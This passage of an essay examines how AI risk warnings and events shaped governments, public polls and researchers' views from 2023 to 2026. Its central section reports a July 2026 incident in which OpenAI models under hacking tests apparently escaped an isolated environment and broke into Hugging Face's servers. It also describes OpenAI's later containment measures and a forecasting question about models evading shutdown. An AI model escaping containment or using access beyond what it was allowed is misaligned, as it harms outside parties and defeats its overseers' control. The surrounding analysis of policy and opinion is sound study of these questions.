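The effect on governments is easier to trace. At the end of March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, the British government published plans for light regulation of AI, designed to encourage innovation. In June, after the extinction statement, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced an international summit on AI safety. ChatGPT had been available throughout, so the change of emphasis was probably due more to the warnings and the people who gave them. Some of those people had met Sunak in May.

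The summit took place on November 1 and 2 at Bletchley Park, where Turing had worked on breaking German codes during the Second World War. The United States, China and the European Union (EU) joined more than two dozen other governments in a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Britain also set up an institute to test advanced models, and the United States announced one of its own. No comparable summit had been planned before ChatGPT was released. The declaration was the least binding of the year's main policies, since it required nothing of governments or companies.

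President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, two days before the summit. Its main new measure on AI risk required companies developing the most powerful models to tell the government about them and share the results of safety tests. Much of the rest dealt with everyday harms such as fraud and discrimination, which officials had been working on for years. The White House had published a nonbinding "AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022, and a federal agency was already drafting guidance on managing AI's risks.

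Biden did not need Congress to issue the order, so a successor could cancel it just as easily. In July 2023 seven AI companies had promised the White House that they would test their models before release. An Ipsos poll that month, listed by AI Impacts, found that 71% of Americans wanted Congress to turn the promises into law and 16% did not. Congress held more hearings and forums but passed no such law.

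The EU had started work on AI rules earliest. *Multifocal analysis of narratives and representations of the European AI Act* reports that, in the EU's consultation on AI, civil society favored strict rules and technology companies opposed having too many. The Commission then proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by use, with tougher rules for uses such as hiring. That approach does not suit a model like GPT-4, which has many uses, from writing cover letters to writing computer viruses. Member states had begun discussing "general-purpose" AI before ChatGPT's release. The position they agreed on December 6, 2022, less than a week after the release, covered such systems but left most of the details for later.

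ChatGPT made rules for general-purpose AI models urgent, and in 2023 the European Parliament demanded that the EU's AI Act impose specific duties on the companies that build them. France, Germany and Italy resisted in November. They preferred codes of conduct, partly to avoid holding back European developers. The compromise reached in December requires all these companies to document their models. Those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include loss of control. Parliament approved the Act on March 13, 2024, and it came into force that August.

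Birkland's view that events speed up or redirect existing work fits the EU best. Its legislature was already considering a bill, so politicians who became alarmed in 2023 could add to it. American politicians had no such bill, and the measures they produced were easier to undo.

### From safety to competition

Interest in AI risk lasted into 2024. At a second summit, in Seoul that May, leading AI companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks from their models. But in September the governor of California vetoed a state bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. The same month Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, warned in a report for the European Commission that Europe was falling behind economically and that its technology rules were part of the reason.

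The change was sharpest in Washington. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later signed another that made American dominance in AI the goal. DeepSeek's R1 model, released the same week, gave supporters of an AI race a rival to cite. In February the third summit met in Paris as the AI Action Summit, without "safety" in its name. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute a few days later. In November the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses.

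Some of the reversal in the fifteen months between the Bletchley and Paris summits had causes other than fading attention to AI risk. The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal Biden's order, so whether the order survived depended on an election in which AI was a minor issue. In Kingdon's terms, the politics had changed while the problem and the proposed solutions stayed the same. Europe's shift is better evidence of fading attention, because the Commission had the same president throughout.

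The public stayed concerned as governments' interest faded. Pew's figure was 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025, so voters were about as uneasy when Vance spoke in Paris as they had been before Bletchley. Downs expected the public to lose interest first and politics to follow. Politicians may have been able to move on because the concern was broad but rarely strong enough to decide a vote. Downs also expected programs to outlast the excitement, and that prediction has held up better. The British and American testing institutes survived under new names, and the EU's duties for makers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025.

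## The AI agents that escaped a test in July 2026

Public concern about AI had barely changed for three years when OpenAI announced in July 2026 that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into another company's computers. This is the closest event so far to the warning shot that Soares and his critics had argued about, because the models did something their developers had neither asked for nor wanted, and did it to a real company.

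### The escape and how the public heard of it

OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack. It had reduced some of their safeguards and put them in a supposedly "highly isolated" environment, but they got onto the internet and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They were apparently looking for information that would help them complete their task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026).

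In mid-July, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but did not say whose it was. On July 21, OpenAI confirmed that the attackers were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced, not yet released model, as ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026) reported.

The escape fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event better than the drone attack in Libya did. It was sudden, it revealed possible future harm, and most politicians learned of OpenAI's role when everyone else did. The victim was also named, and the company responsible admitted its role. But nobody was hurt, and a break-in at a technology company provides little footage for television.

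OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a less serious incident in September, when one of the company's research models gained limited access to the internet. Cyberattacks by people using AI agents became much more common that fall, according to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. These attacks were not warning shots, because the AI was doing what the attackers wanted.

### The word "rogue"

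Some people objected to headlines that called the models "rogue". They thought the outcome should not have been very surprising, because OpenAI's staff had turned off some of the safeguards and told the models to practice hacking. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, pointed out that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and needed to raise money. In his view, the company has always told a story about how dangerous its models are, which investors take to mean that the models are powerful. He added that the abilities that let a model attack a computer system also help people defend one.

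OpenAI did not invent the attack, though suspicion about its motives is reasonable. Hugging Face had reported the attack the week before and already concluded that an AI agent carried it out from start to finish. Hugging Face also had a message to promote, since its chief executive said the incident proved that AI safety needs openness and broad access to AI. The two companies agreed on the main facts despite their different interests.

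The models seem to have been pursuing the goal OpenAI gave them, which was to complete a test, by means that OpenAI had tried to rule out. "Rogue" is misleading if it suggests that they had developed ambitions of their own. The incident is close to what many people who worry about AI risk have in mind. A more capable system could do much more damage in the same way while pursuing only the goals its developers had given it.

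Soares told the Associated Press that people should take the incident as "a warning shot to not make them smarter", and that this would probably require global cooperation. This is consistent with his prediction four years earlier that a warning shot would change little, because that prediction was about what people would do, not what they should do.

### Questions asked more than once

On July 24, three days after OpenAI's announcement, Ipsos began a poll for Reuters that asked about AI's impact on society. Of the 1,248 respondents, 34% called it negative, 11% called it positive and 53% chose "mix of positive and negative" (Ipsos, 2026). By September 20 the negative share was 39%, up from 36% in August and the highest since the question was first used in March, according to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). The positive share was still 11%. Reuters described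 everyone else as unsure or not answering, but most of them probably chose the mixed answer if the September poll offered the same options as July's.

The rise since August is too small to count. Reuters did not say which August poll produced the 36%, and there are three candidates. Ipsos (2026) interviewed 1,166 people between August 14 and 17. Ipsos' *Cost of living remains top of mind for voters* (2026) covers a poll of 1,167 people at the end of the month. For the largest, which ran from July 29 to August 3, Ipsos (2026) interviewed 4,505. With 1,277 respondents in September and 1,166 in August, Franklin's formula gives:

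1.96 × √( 0.39 × 0.61/1,277 + 0.36 × 0.64/1,166 ) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 points

Weighting raises the margin of error to about 3.9 points. If the 36% came from the largest poll, the margin would be about 3.1 points, still slightly more than a 3-point rise. Rounding adds to the doubt, because the unrounded results could differ by anything from 2 to 4 points.

The 5-point rise from July to September is larger than its margin of error of about 3.9 points, so opinion probably got worse. But both polls took place after the announcement, so they don't compare opinion before and after it. Concern was higher in September than in the week of the announcement. If the escape alone had frightened people, concern should have peaked soon after the news and then faded. Unless some people heard about the escape late or took time to see why it mattered, something that happened in August or September is a better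 explanation.

Quinnipiac asked the same question twice and found no such rise. In March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% expected more good, according to Roser. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, reports 53% and 34%, which it describes as little changed. But this question, like Pew's, is about daily life, which the break-in at Hugging Face did not affect for most people.

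Surveys taken before OpenAI's announcement give a mixed picture of where opinion was heading. Gallup (2026) found in May that Americans had become less positive about AI after two years of improving attitudes, with the largest change among young adults. But the Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, found no decline between the winter and the summer. The share of respondents who expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over the next ten years was 42% in February and March (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *AI Topline*, 2026) and 39% from June 16 to July 19 (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *AI W38 Topline*, 2026). The later survey ended two days before the announcement, so it is a good baseline for future surveys that ask the same question.

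The essay *Current Attitudes Toward AI Provide Little Data Relevant to Attitudes Toward AGI* had suggested that attitudes could change within weeks, but nothing like that happened after July. The essay's defenders could reply that the models were only trying to finish a test and did not have the persistent goals it described. That may be right, but the public had just heard about AI agents that escaped and attacked a company, and answers to the repeated survey questions changed by a few points at most.

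### Questions with nothing to compare them to

That fall's most alarming results came from questions for which the pollsters reported no earlier answers. Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they wanted to slow the technology down rather than stop it (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, 64% of 2,140 adults said AI was developing too fast (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In an October poll by ABC, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos, 57% of respondents called AI bad for society (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026).

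YouGov had asked one question about human extinction before, and its *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* breaks down the answers by ideology.

| Poll | Answer | Result | Earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, September | AI's impact on society is negative | 39% | 34% in July, 36% in August |
| Quinnipiac, September | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 53% | 55% in March |
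| YouGov | Concerned about AI ending humanity | liberals 61%, conservatives 44% | 42% and 45% in 2023 |
| Quinnipiac, September | Concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% | none reported |
| CBS News, September | Worried that AI will act on its own to harm people | most | none reported |
| AP-NORC, September | AI is developing too fast | 64% | none reported |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | AI is bad for society | 57% | none reported |
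| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | High risk of human extinction from AI | 33% | none reported |

Quinnipiac's 73% is not directly comparable with the 55% who told Monmouth in January 2023 that they were worried about AI's threat to the human race. The questions were worded differently, and wording matters a great deal on this subject. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely can still be "somewhat concerned" that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival. Calling the risk of extinction high is a much stronger statement, and only 33% did so in the ABC poll, taken weeks after Quinnipiac's.

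In that poll, 73% of people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, as OpenAI's models had done. This was the largest share for any of the several dangers in the poll, and extinction had the smallest. There is no earlier figure for hacking, so we can't tell whether the share rose after the incident. People were already worried about hacking in 2018, as Zhang and Dafoe's survey showed.

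None of this made AI a leading political issue. When Ipsos asked in late July for the most important problem facing the country, AI was not among the 14 problems listed in the results, which ranged from the economy to education. In the poll that ended on August 3, about half of Americans said the cost of living would matter most to their vote in November.

### People misusing AI, and AI acting alone

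Even after the escape, 52% of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll said they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so. Respondents had to choose one, so some of the 52% may have been very worried about both. There is no earlier result to compare, so we also can't tell whether the July incident raised the 33% from something lower.

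The majority had good reasons for their answer. Criminals and hostile governments are familiar dangers, and AI gives them a new tool. An AI agent that attacks a company on its own is a much newer danger, and the one public example had injured nobody. The answer still matters for policy because the two dangers need different remedies. Keeping criminals away from a powerful model would not have prevented the July attack, which began inside the company that built the model.

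### A wider gap between the parties

Democrats were much more worried than Republicans. In YouGov's September poll, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction.

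In 2023, YouGov found conservatives slightly more concerned than liberals about AI ending humanity, by 45% to 42%. Liberals' concern then rose by 19 points while conservatives' stayed about the same. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, but bias in who joins it would not easily explain why the two groups changed so differently.

A change confined to liberals looks more like the result of politics than of a frightening event, because an event that everyone hears about should worry both sides at least a little. President Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax", and people often follow their own party's leaders on subjects they know little about. The July incident cannot have started the division, because Pew had already found Democrats more concerned than Republicans in June. YouGov's figures are too far apart in time to show whether the incident widened it.

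If the division grows, AI risk could become like school shootings, which DeLeo and colleagues describe as getting plenty of attention but leading to very little new policy. The parties still agree on some of what should happen, however. Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority.

### What else could have raised concern

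Much of the AI news in August and September was about warnings from people who build AI. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) describes leaders of AI companies calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. In September, a researcher left Anthropic over fears that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. In that month's Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news about companies calling for slower development and more oversight, while 55% thought slowing down would be good and 13% thought it would be bad.

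These warnings fit the timing of the rise better than the escape does, since the negative share was higher in September than in the days after OpenAI's announcement. But the two effects are hard to separate, because the escape may have prompted some people to speak out and so affected public opinion indirectly. The same problem arose with the warnings of 2023.

Worry about jobs was widespread before July. In May, 65% of Americans told CBS News (2026) that AI would reduce the number of jobs. A month later, half feared that it could put someone in their household out of work, according to The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026). Democrats were again more worried, by 61% to 47%.

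Data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run AI, gave people a local reason to dislike it. Residents complained about noise and other effects on their communities. At least 44% of Americans opposed building more data centers in June, according to Ipsos, and about two-thirds did in the ABC poll in October. The polls may have asked about this differently, so the increase could be smaller than it looks. Candidates took up the issue before the midterm elections on November 3, which gave voters a reason to associate AI with a party they dislike.

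People also mix these worries together. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota who took part in the AP-NORC poll, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job. He imagined self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night, then brought up *The Terminator*. A pollster who asked him whether AI was developing too fast would have recorded a single answer for all these worries.

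To separate the causes, pollsters would have to repeat several questions at the same time. The escape should have raised fear of AI acting on its own more than fear of unemployment, while a campaign against data centers should have raised neither. Pollsters asked about all these subjects that fall, but mostly for the first time, so there were few earlier results for comparison.

### What OpenAI and the government did

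OpenAI changed its practices more quickly than the government did. On August 18, four weeks after its announcement, it said it would pause some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks, Axios reported. The incident in September led to a broader pause, and OpenAI stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1.

OpenAI then changed its safety procedures, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*. Its most advanced models now train without live access to the internet, and the company uses its strongest models to look for weaknesses in the containment. A central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Staff must also review a model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before its release.

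Christiano expected early failures to have this effect. But OpenAI's rules apply only to OpenAI, and it can change them. Both pauses in training were short.

Representative Greg Casar of Texas responded to the July incident by calling for regulation. In September he and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain traits that might lead to it, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department for AI. In November Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, would be a priority in the next Congress, according to the magazine *Reason*. Sanders was still urging the full ban in early December, when he called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech.

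The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in October that it had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic as part of an inquiry that began that summer. CBS News reported that the commission wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later in October the commission also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. It can investigate unfair or deceptive practices, which could include misleading customers about safety, but its powers were not designed to limit how capable a model may become.

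President Trump preferred to leave the matter largely to the companies. He met several technology leaders at the White House on September 29 and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. This probably reassured few voters, since 74% of respondents in Quinnipiac's poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted those companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. But neither party had much to gain from the issue in November, because 23% of respondents trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

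The federal government already had one relevant policy. In June, Trump had signed an executive order asking companies to give the government up to a month before release to examine their most advanced models for national security risks. Such a check would have come too late for the July escape, because one of the two models was still in testing.

None of these responses had become law by early December. The Sanders and Casar bill had not passed, the trade commission was relying on existing powers, and OpenAI had written its own rules. So far, events had gone as Soares predicted. The incident got attention and led to some useful precautions, but it did not restrict the development of more capable AI. However, fewer than five months had passed, and Congress took longer than that to act even after Sputnik.

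### A famous proof

Some of the most impressive demonstrations of AI's capabilities yet came in the same months. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are distributed, was probably the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day.

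There is no sign yet that the proof changed public opinion on AI, but there has been little chance to detect a change. The last of the fall's major polls, by ABC, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos, ended on October 13, more than five weeks before Alpöge released the proof.

The earlier results in mathematics offer a weak test. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis on the website LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as solved in the six months before December, during a wave of work by AI. Some of that work therefore came before the September polls. Yet the share of Americans who called AI's impact on society positive was 11% in both July and September. If the public heard about the discoveries, the news did not make many more people enthusiastic.

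The proof also lacks most of what made other demonstrations memorable. Kasparov and Lee Sedol lost in front of an audience, and anyone could try ChatGPT, but very few people can follow even a short proof in number theory. The result was not a defeat for any country either, since an American company announced it and mathematicians everywhere can use it. People who heard about it might reasonably conclude that AI is good for science. CBS News found in September that Americans were already optimistic about AI's scientific advances and worried about their jobs, so the proof may just confirm their optimism about science.

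## Whether AI researchers changed their minds

AI researchers could judge the newest systems for themselves, while most people who answered polls about AI relied on others to tell them what those systems could do. Many researchers also knew the arguments about AI risk before the systems arrived. But they had a reason to resist those arguments, since accepting them could mean regretting their own work.

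### A book and some famous names

No single demonstration set off the rise in concern about AI risk in 2014 and 2015. Stuart Russell had begun speaking about the danger in 2013, and in the spring of 2014 he, Stephen Hawking and others published an article about it. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out that summer. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) notes that Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised the book, and that the publicity may have helped bring money and researchers into the field. Neural networks had been improving quickly since 2012, which probably made the warnings more believable. But the warnings were arguments about future machines, and AlphaGo did not play Lee Sedol until 2016.

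Two senior AI researchers, Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz, replied in *Rise of Concerns About AI* (2015) that the alarm came mostly from prominent people outside computer science. They judged the risk of losing control of AI to be very small and far in the future, though they wanted researchers to study it. They were more worried about bugs, cyberattacks, confusion when control passes between a person and a machine, the effects of automation on jobs and wages, and machines that follow instructions too literally. For example, a self-driving car told to reach the airport as quickly as possible might drive at 125 miles per hour. They saw many stories about out-of-control superintelligence as variations on this problem of literal instructions, so they disagreed with Bostrom partly about timing.

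Other researchers were more dismissive. Andrew Ng, who led research at the Chinese company Baidu, compared the worry to fearing overpopulation on Mars. Journalists often quoted Ng and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, as if they spoke for the whole field. The blogger Scott Alexander responded in *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015) by listing respected researchers who took the danger seriously. One was Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who expected AI to pass human level in the mid-2020s, "though many people won't accept that this has happened".

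Russell was also on the list. He had found that senior colleagues who had never publicly expressed concern were "privately thinking that we do need to take this issue very seriously". Two years later, Yudkowsky described the same situation, in which each person's silence reassured the others. But some people spoke up without a fire alarm, as Grace would have expected.

### Three changes of mind in 2023

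Yoshua Bengio describes in detail how he changed his mind in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023). He had read a draft of *Human Compatible*, Russell's 2019 book on AI risk, and understood the argument, but he thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away and carried on with his work. When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it did. He decided that the best systems had mastered language and were "essentially passing the Turing test". GPT-4 then showed progress in deliberate reasoning. He had expected this to need new methods, but the improvement probably came mostly from more computing power and data.

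The chatbots changed Bengio's mind about how soon the danger would come. He now expected human-level AI within 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. This made him return to arguments he had set aside, and after reading more about safety he concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. A machine's ability to hold a conversation had alarmed one leading expert two years before anyone ran the three-party Turing test.

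The change was hard for Bengio, who needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust, according to TIME. He thinks researchers find comfort in reassuring arguments because it is painful to believe that their work could be destructive, and he accepts that his own views may be biased too. Fortune reports that he later founded LawZero, a nonprofit with $30 million in funding, to build AI that does not act as an agent and can help keep other systems safe.

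Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer thought so. In interviews he mentioned that PaLM, a Google language model, could explain why a joke was funny, which he had long considered a test of real understanding.

Hinton's other reason, as Bengio summarizes it, was that computers can share knowledge much faster than brains can. Many copies of one digital model can each learn from different data, then share what they have learned by exchanging trillions of numbers. People have to put their knowledge into words, and speech carries only about 39 bits per second. An AI could therefore learn from far more than any person could experience, even if it used the same principles as the brain.

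Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote the 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* about minds and machines, named a series of events that changed his mind. In an interview for Kim's *Doug Hofstadter* (2023), he said he had grown up with computers so rigid that one typing error ruined a program. He had expected anything close to a human mind to be hundreds of years away. Then Deep Blue beat Kasparov, programs beat the best Go players, translation improved, and chatbots began answering difficult questions and writing poetry. He said his core beliefs were collapsing. He feared that AI would soon surpass humanity, perhaps in five years or 20, and thought it conceivable that AI would destroy us.

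Hofstadter was frightened before ChatGPT. He told a meeting of Google engineers in 2014 that he was "terrified", though he was then most troubled by the thought that machines might imitate human creativity with shallow tricks. The Decoder (2023) quotes him calling it "a deep mistake" to treat chatbots as reliable authorities about the world. He is one of the few people who say the game matches helped change their minds, and even for him they were only part of a longer series of developments.

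All three men described their change of mind afterwards, and they are well known partly because they changed, so their accounts can't show how common such changes were. In 2023 they decided that advanced AI was coming much sooner than they had thought, but the idea that it might be dangerous was not new to them.

### Researchers who were not persuaded

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio. He had seen the same chatbots but told the BBC in June 2023 that fears of AI taking over the world were "preposterously ridiculous". He argued that language models learn mainly from text, understand the physical world less well than a cat does and cannot really plan, so they will not lead to human-level AI. He also thought that the desire to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence. He expected engineers to choose an AI's goals and to make it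 safer through repeated improvement, as they did with jet engines.

In his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Bengio admits that he used to think it was pointless to write safety rules for a technology that did not exist yet. He agrees with skeptics that the systems of 2023 lacked something fundamental, but replies that companies are spending billions of dollars to find the missing pieces and might succeed within a few years. He adds that an AI that understood what we wanted might still not do it.

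The same document proposes a way to break the disagreement into parts. Assume that society makes no relevant new rules. Let A be the chance that within ten years we know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company could afford. If so, let B be the chance that somebody deliberately uses it to attempt something catastrophic, and C the chance that somebody makes it autonomous with dangerous goals. Let D be the chance that existing defenses protect us anyway. Then:

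risk = A × (1 − (1 − B)(1 − C)) × (1 − D)

The middle term is the chance that at least one of the two kinds of dangerous use happens. In an invented example, two researchers see GPT-4 and raise A from 10% to 60%, and both put B and C at 50%. The first has little faith in our defenses and puts D at 50%, so their estimate of the risk rises from about 4% to 22.5%. The second puts D at 99%, so their estimate rises from under 0.1% to 0.45%. Both estimates have grown sixfold, but the second researcher can still reasonably call the danger remote. A demonstration of what AI can do may change A a great deal while providing little evidence about D.

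The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also disagree with Bengio about more than the latest model's abilities. They regard AI as a "normal technology" that people can keep under control, and whose effects arrive gradually as people and institutions learn to use it. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed some users in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that anyone the disappointment had nudged toward their view might not have understood it. Their view did not depend on how well any single model performed, so a strong new model would be unlikely to refute it.

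Other critics object to what worried researchers choose to talk about. Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* describes a talk in which Bengio warned about future AI deceiving its creators but did not discuss how fake videos already affect public debate. A critic can make this complaint without a firm opinion on the chance of extinction.

### Surveys of the field

Surveys can show whether the famous cases were typical. Alexander cites one from 2014 by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, in which AI researchers on average gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. People who already took the idea of human-level AI seriously may have been more likely to reply.

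In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts put similar questions to researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In one question, it asked them to assume that machines would eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to say how good or bad the long-run effect would be. The worst option was "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Even chance of such machines by | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome |
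|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% |

The 2022 survey took place in the summer before ChatGPT's release and the next one in October 2023, so they give a rare before-and-after comparison on repeated questions. The expected date had barely changed in the previous six years, but it moved 13 years earlier between these two surveys, while the median risk estimate stayed the same.

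Those results are compatible, because researchers had to judge the outcome assuming that the machines would exist. A researcher could move the expected arrival date from 2060 to 2047 and still expect the same outcome. Bengio reacted differently because an earlier date left less time to solve the safety problem. The median can also hide changes among people well above or below it, especially when many respondents choose round numbers.

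Most researchers did not reply, and the 2023 survey covered more conferences than the earlier ones, so some of the change in dates may come from who answered. The dates also depend on the question. In 2023 respondents gave an even chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but when AI Impacts asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. The 5% chance is still a serious risk, and depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of the 2023 respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

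### An attempt to find an event that would settle it

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, had 22 people who disagreed about AI risk spend eight weeks looking for events that would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call this an adversarial collaboration in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Nine of the 11 skeptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests, and the other two were specialists. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, had recommended some of them.

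Participants debated online and had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other side, in which the two summarized each other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. By the end, both sides could explain the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed.

The skeptics and the worried group estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates. Three of them said they did so because policymakers or the public had begun taking the danger seriously, making precautions more likely.

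The participants and organizers thought of about 250 possible events and turned the best into forecasting questions, most of which would have an answer by 2030. A useful question, or "crux", had to have a reasonable chance of being answered either way, and the answer had to change people's estimates. The skeptics' low estimates limited how much they could expect to change their minds, because a person's estimate today should equal the average of their possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone at 0.1% therefore can't expect more than a 10% chance of learning something that raises their estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%.

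The best crux for bringing the two sides together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the question's effect with a typical pair, a skeptic they call Blake and a worried participant they call Yael.

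| Chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave a 15% chance that testers would find the abilities and Yael gave 31.5%. Averaging their odds geometrically gives 22.2%, so the gap they should expect in 2030 is:

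0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, which gives a slightly larger reduction of 5.35%, from 22.7 points to 21.48. By either method, the best crux they found would leave about 95% of the disagreement.

Yael and Blake would also end up further apart if the alarming discovery were made. They would move closer only if years passed without it, because Yael would become slightly less worried. Other skeptics would react more strongly to the discovery than Blake, with their median estimate rising tenfold to 1%, but the median skeptic gave the discovery only a 1% chance. The escape of July 2026 resembles the event in this question but doesn't clearly meet its terms, because the question also required models to be able to copy themselves and avoid being shut down.

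For both sides, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The skeptics' question was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more, and the worried group's was whether at least three of five named safety researchers, including Soares and Christiano, would halve their estimates. This fits Grace's suggestion that a respected person's judgment may matter more than a technical milestone, but the two sides respected different people. The superforecasters would reassure the worried group much less than the safety researchers would, and the typical skeptic would ignore the safety researchers.

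The groups agreed much more about the distant future. The skeptics gave a 30% chance that within a thousand years AI would have one of several terrible effects, such as extinction or a collapse in human well-being, and the worried group gave 40%. But the median expected date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 among the skeptics and 2045 among the worried group. The skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived.

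Scholars in other fields who try this kind of collaboration rarely abandon their theories either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. Many of them could run studies together, but nobody can run an experiment on whether AI will destroy humanity. Rosenberg and colleagues also chose people who disagreed strongly, so researchers with less settled views might change their minds more easily.

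### Forecasters who expected too little

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts about AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it too, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two had passed that by July. Todd was also too cautious, even though he had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a real possibility. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but the best models reached 94% by September.

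An earlier tournament, in 2022, had a similar result. Superforecasters expected an AI to win gold in 2035 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the experts put it at 3%.

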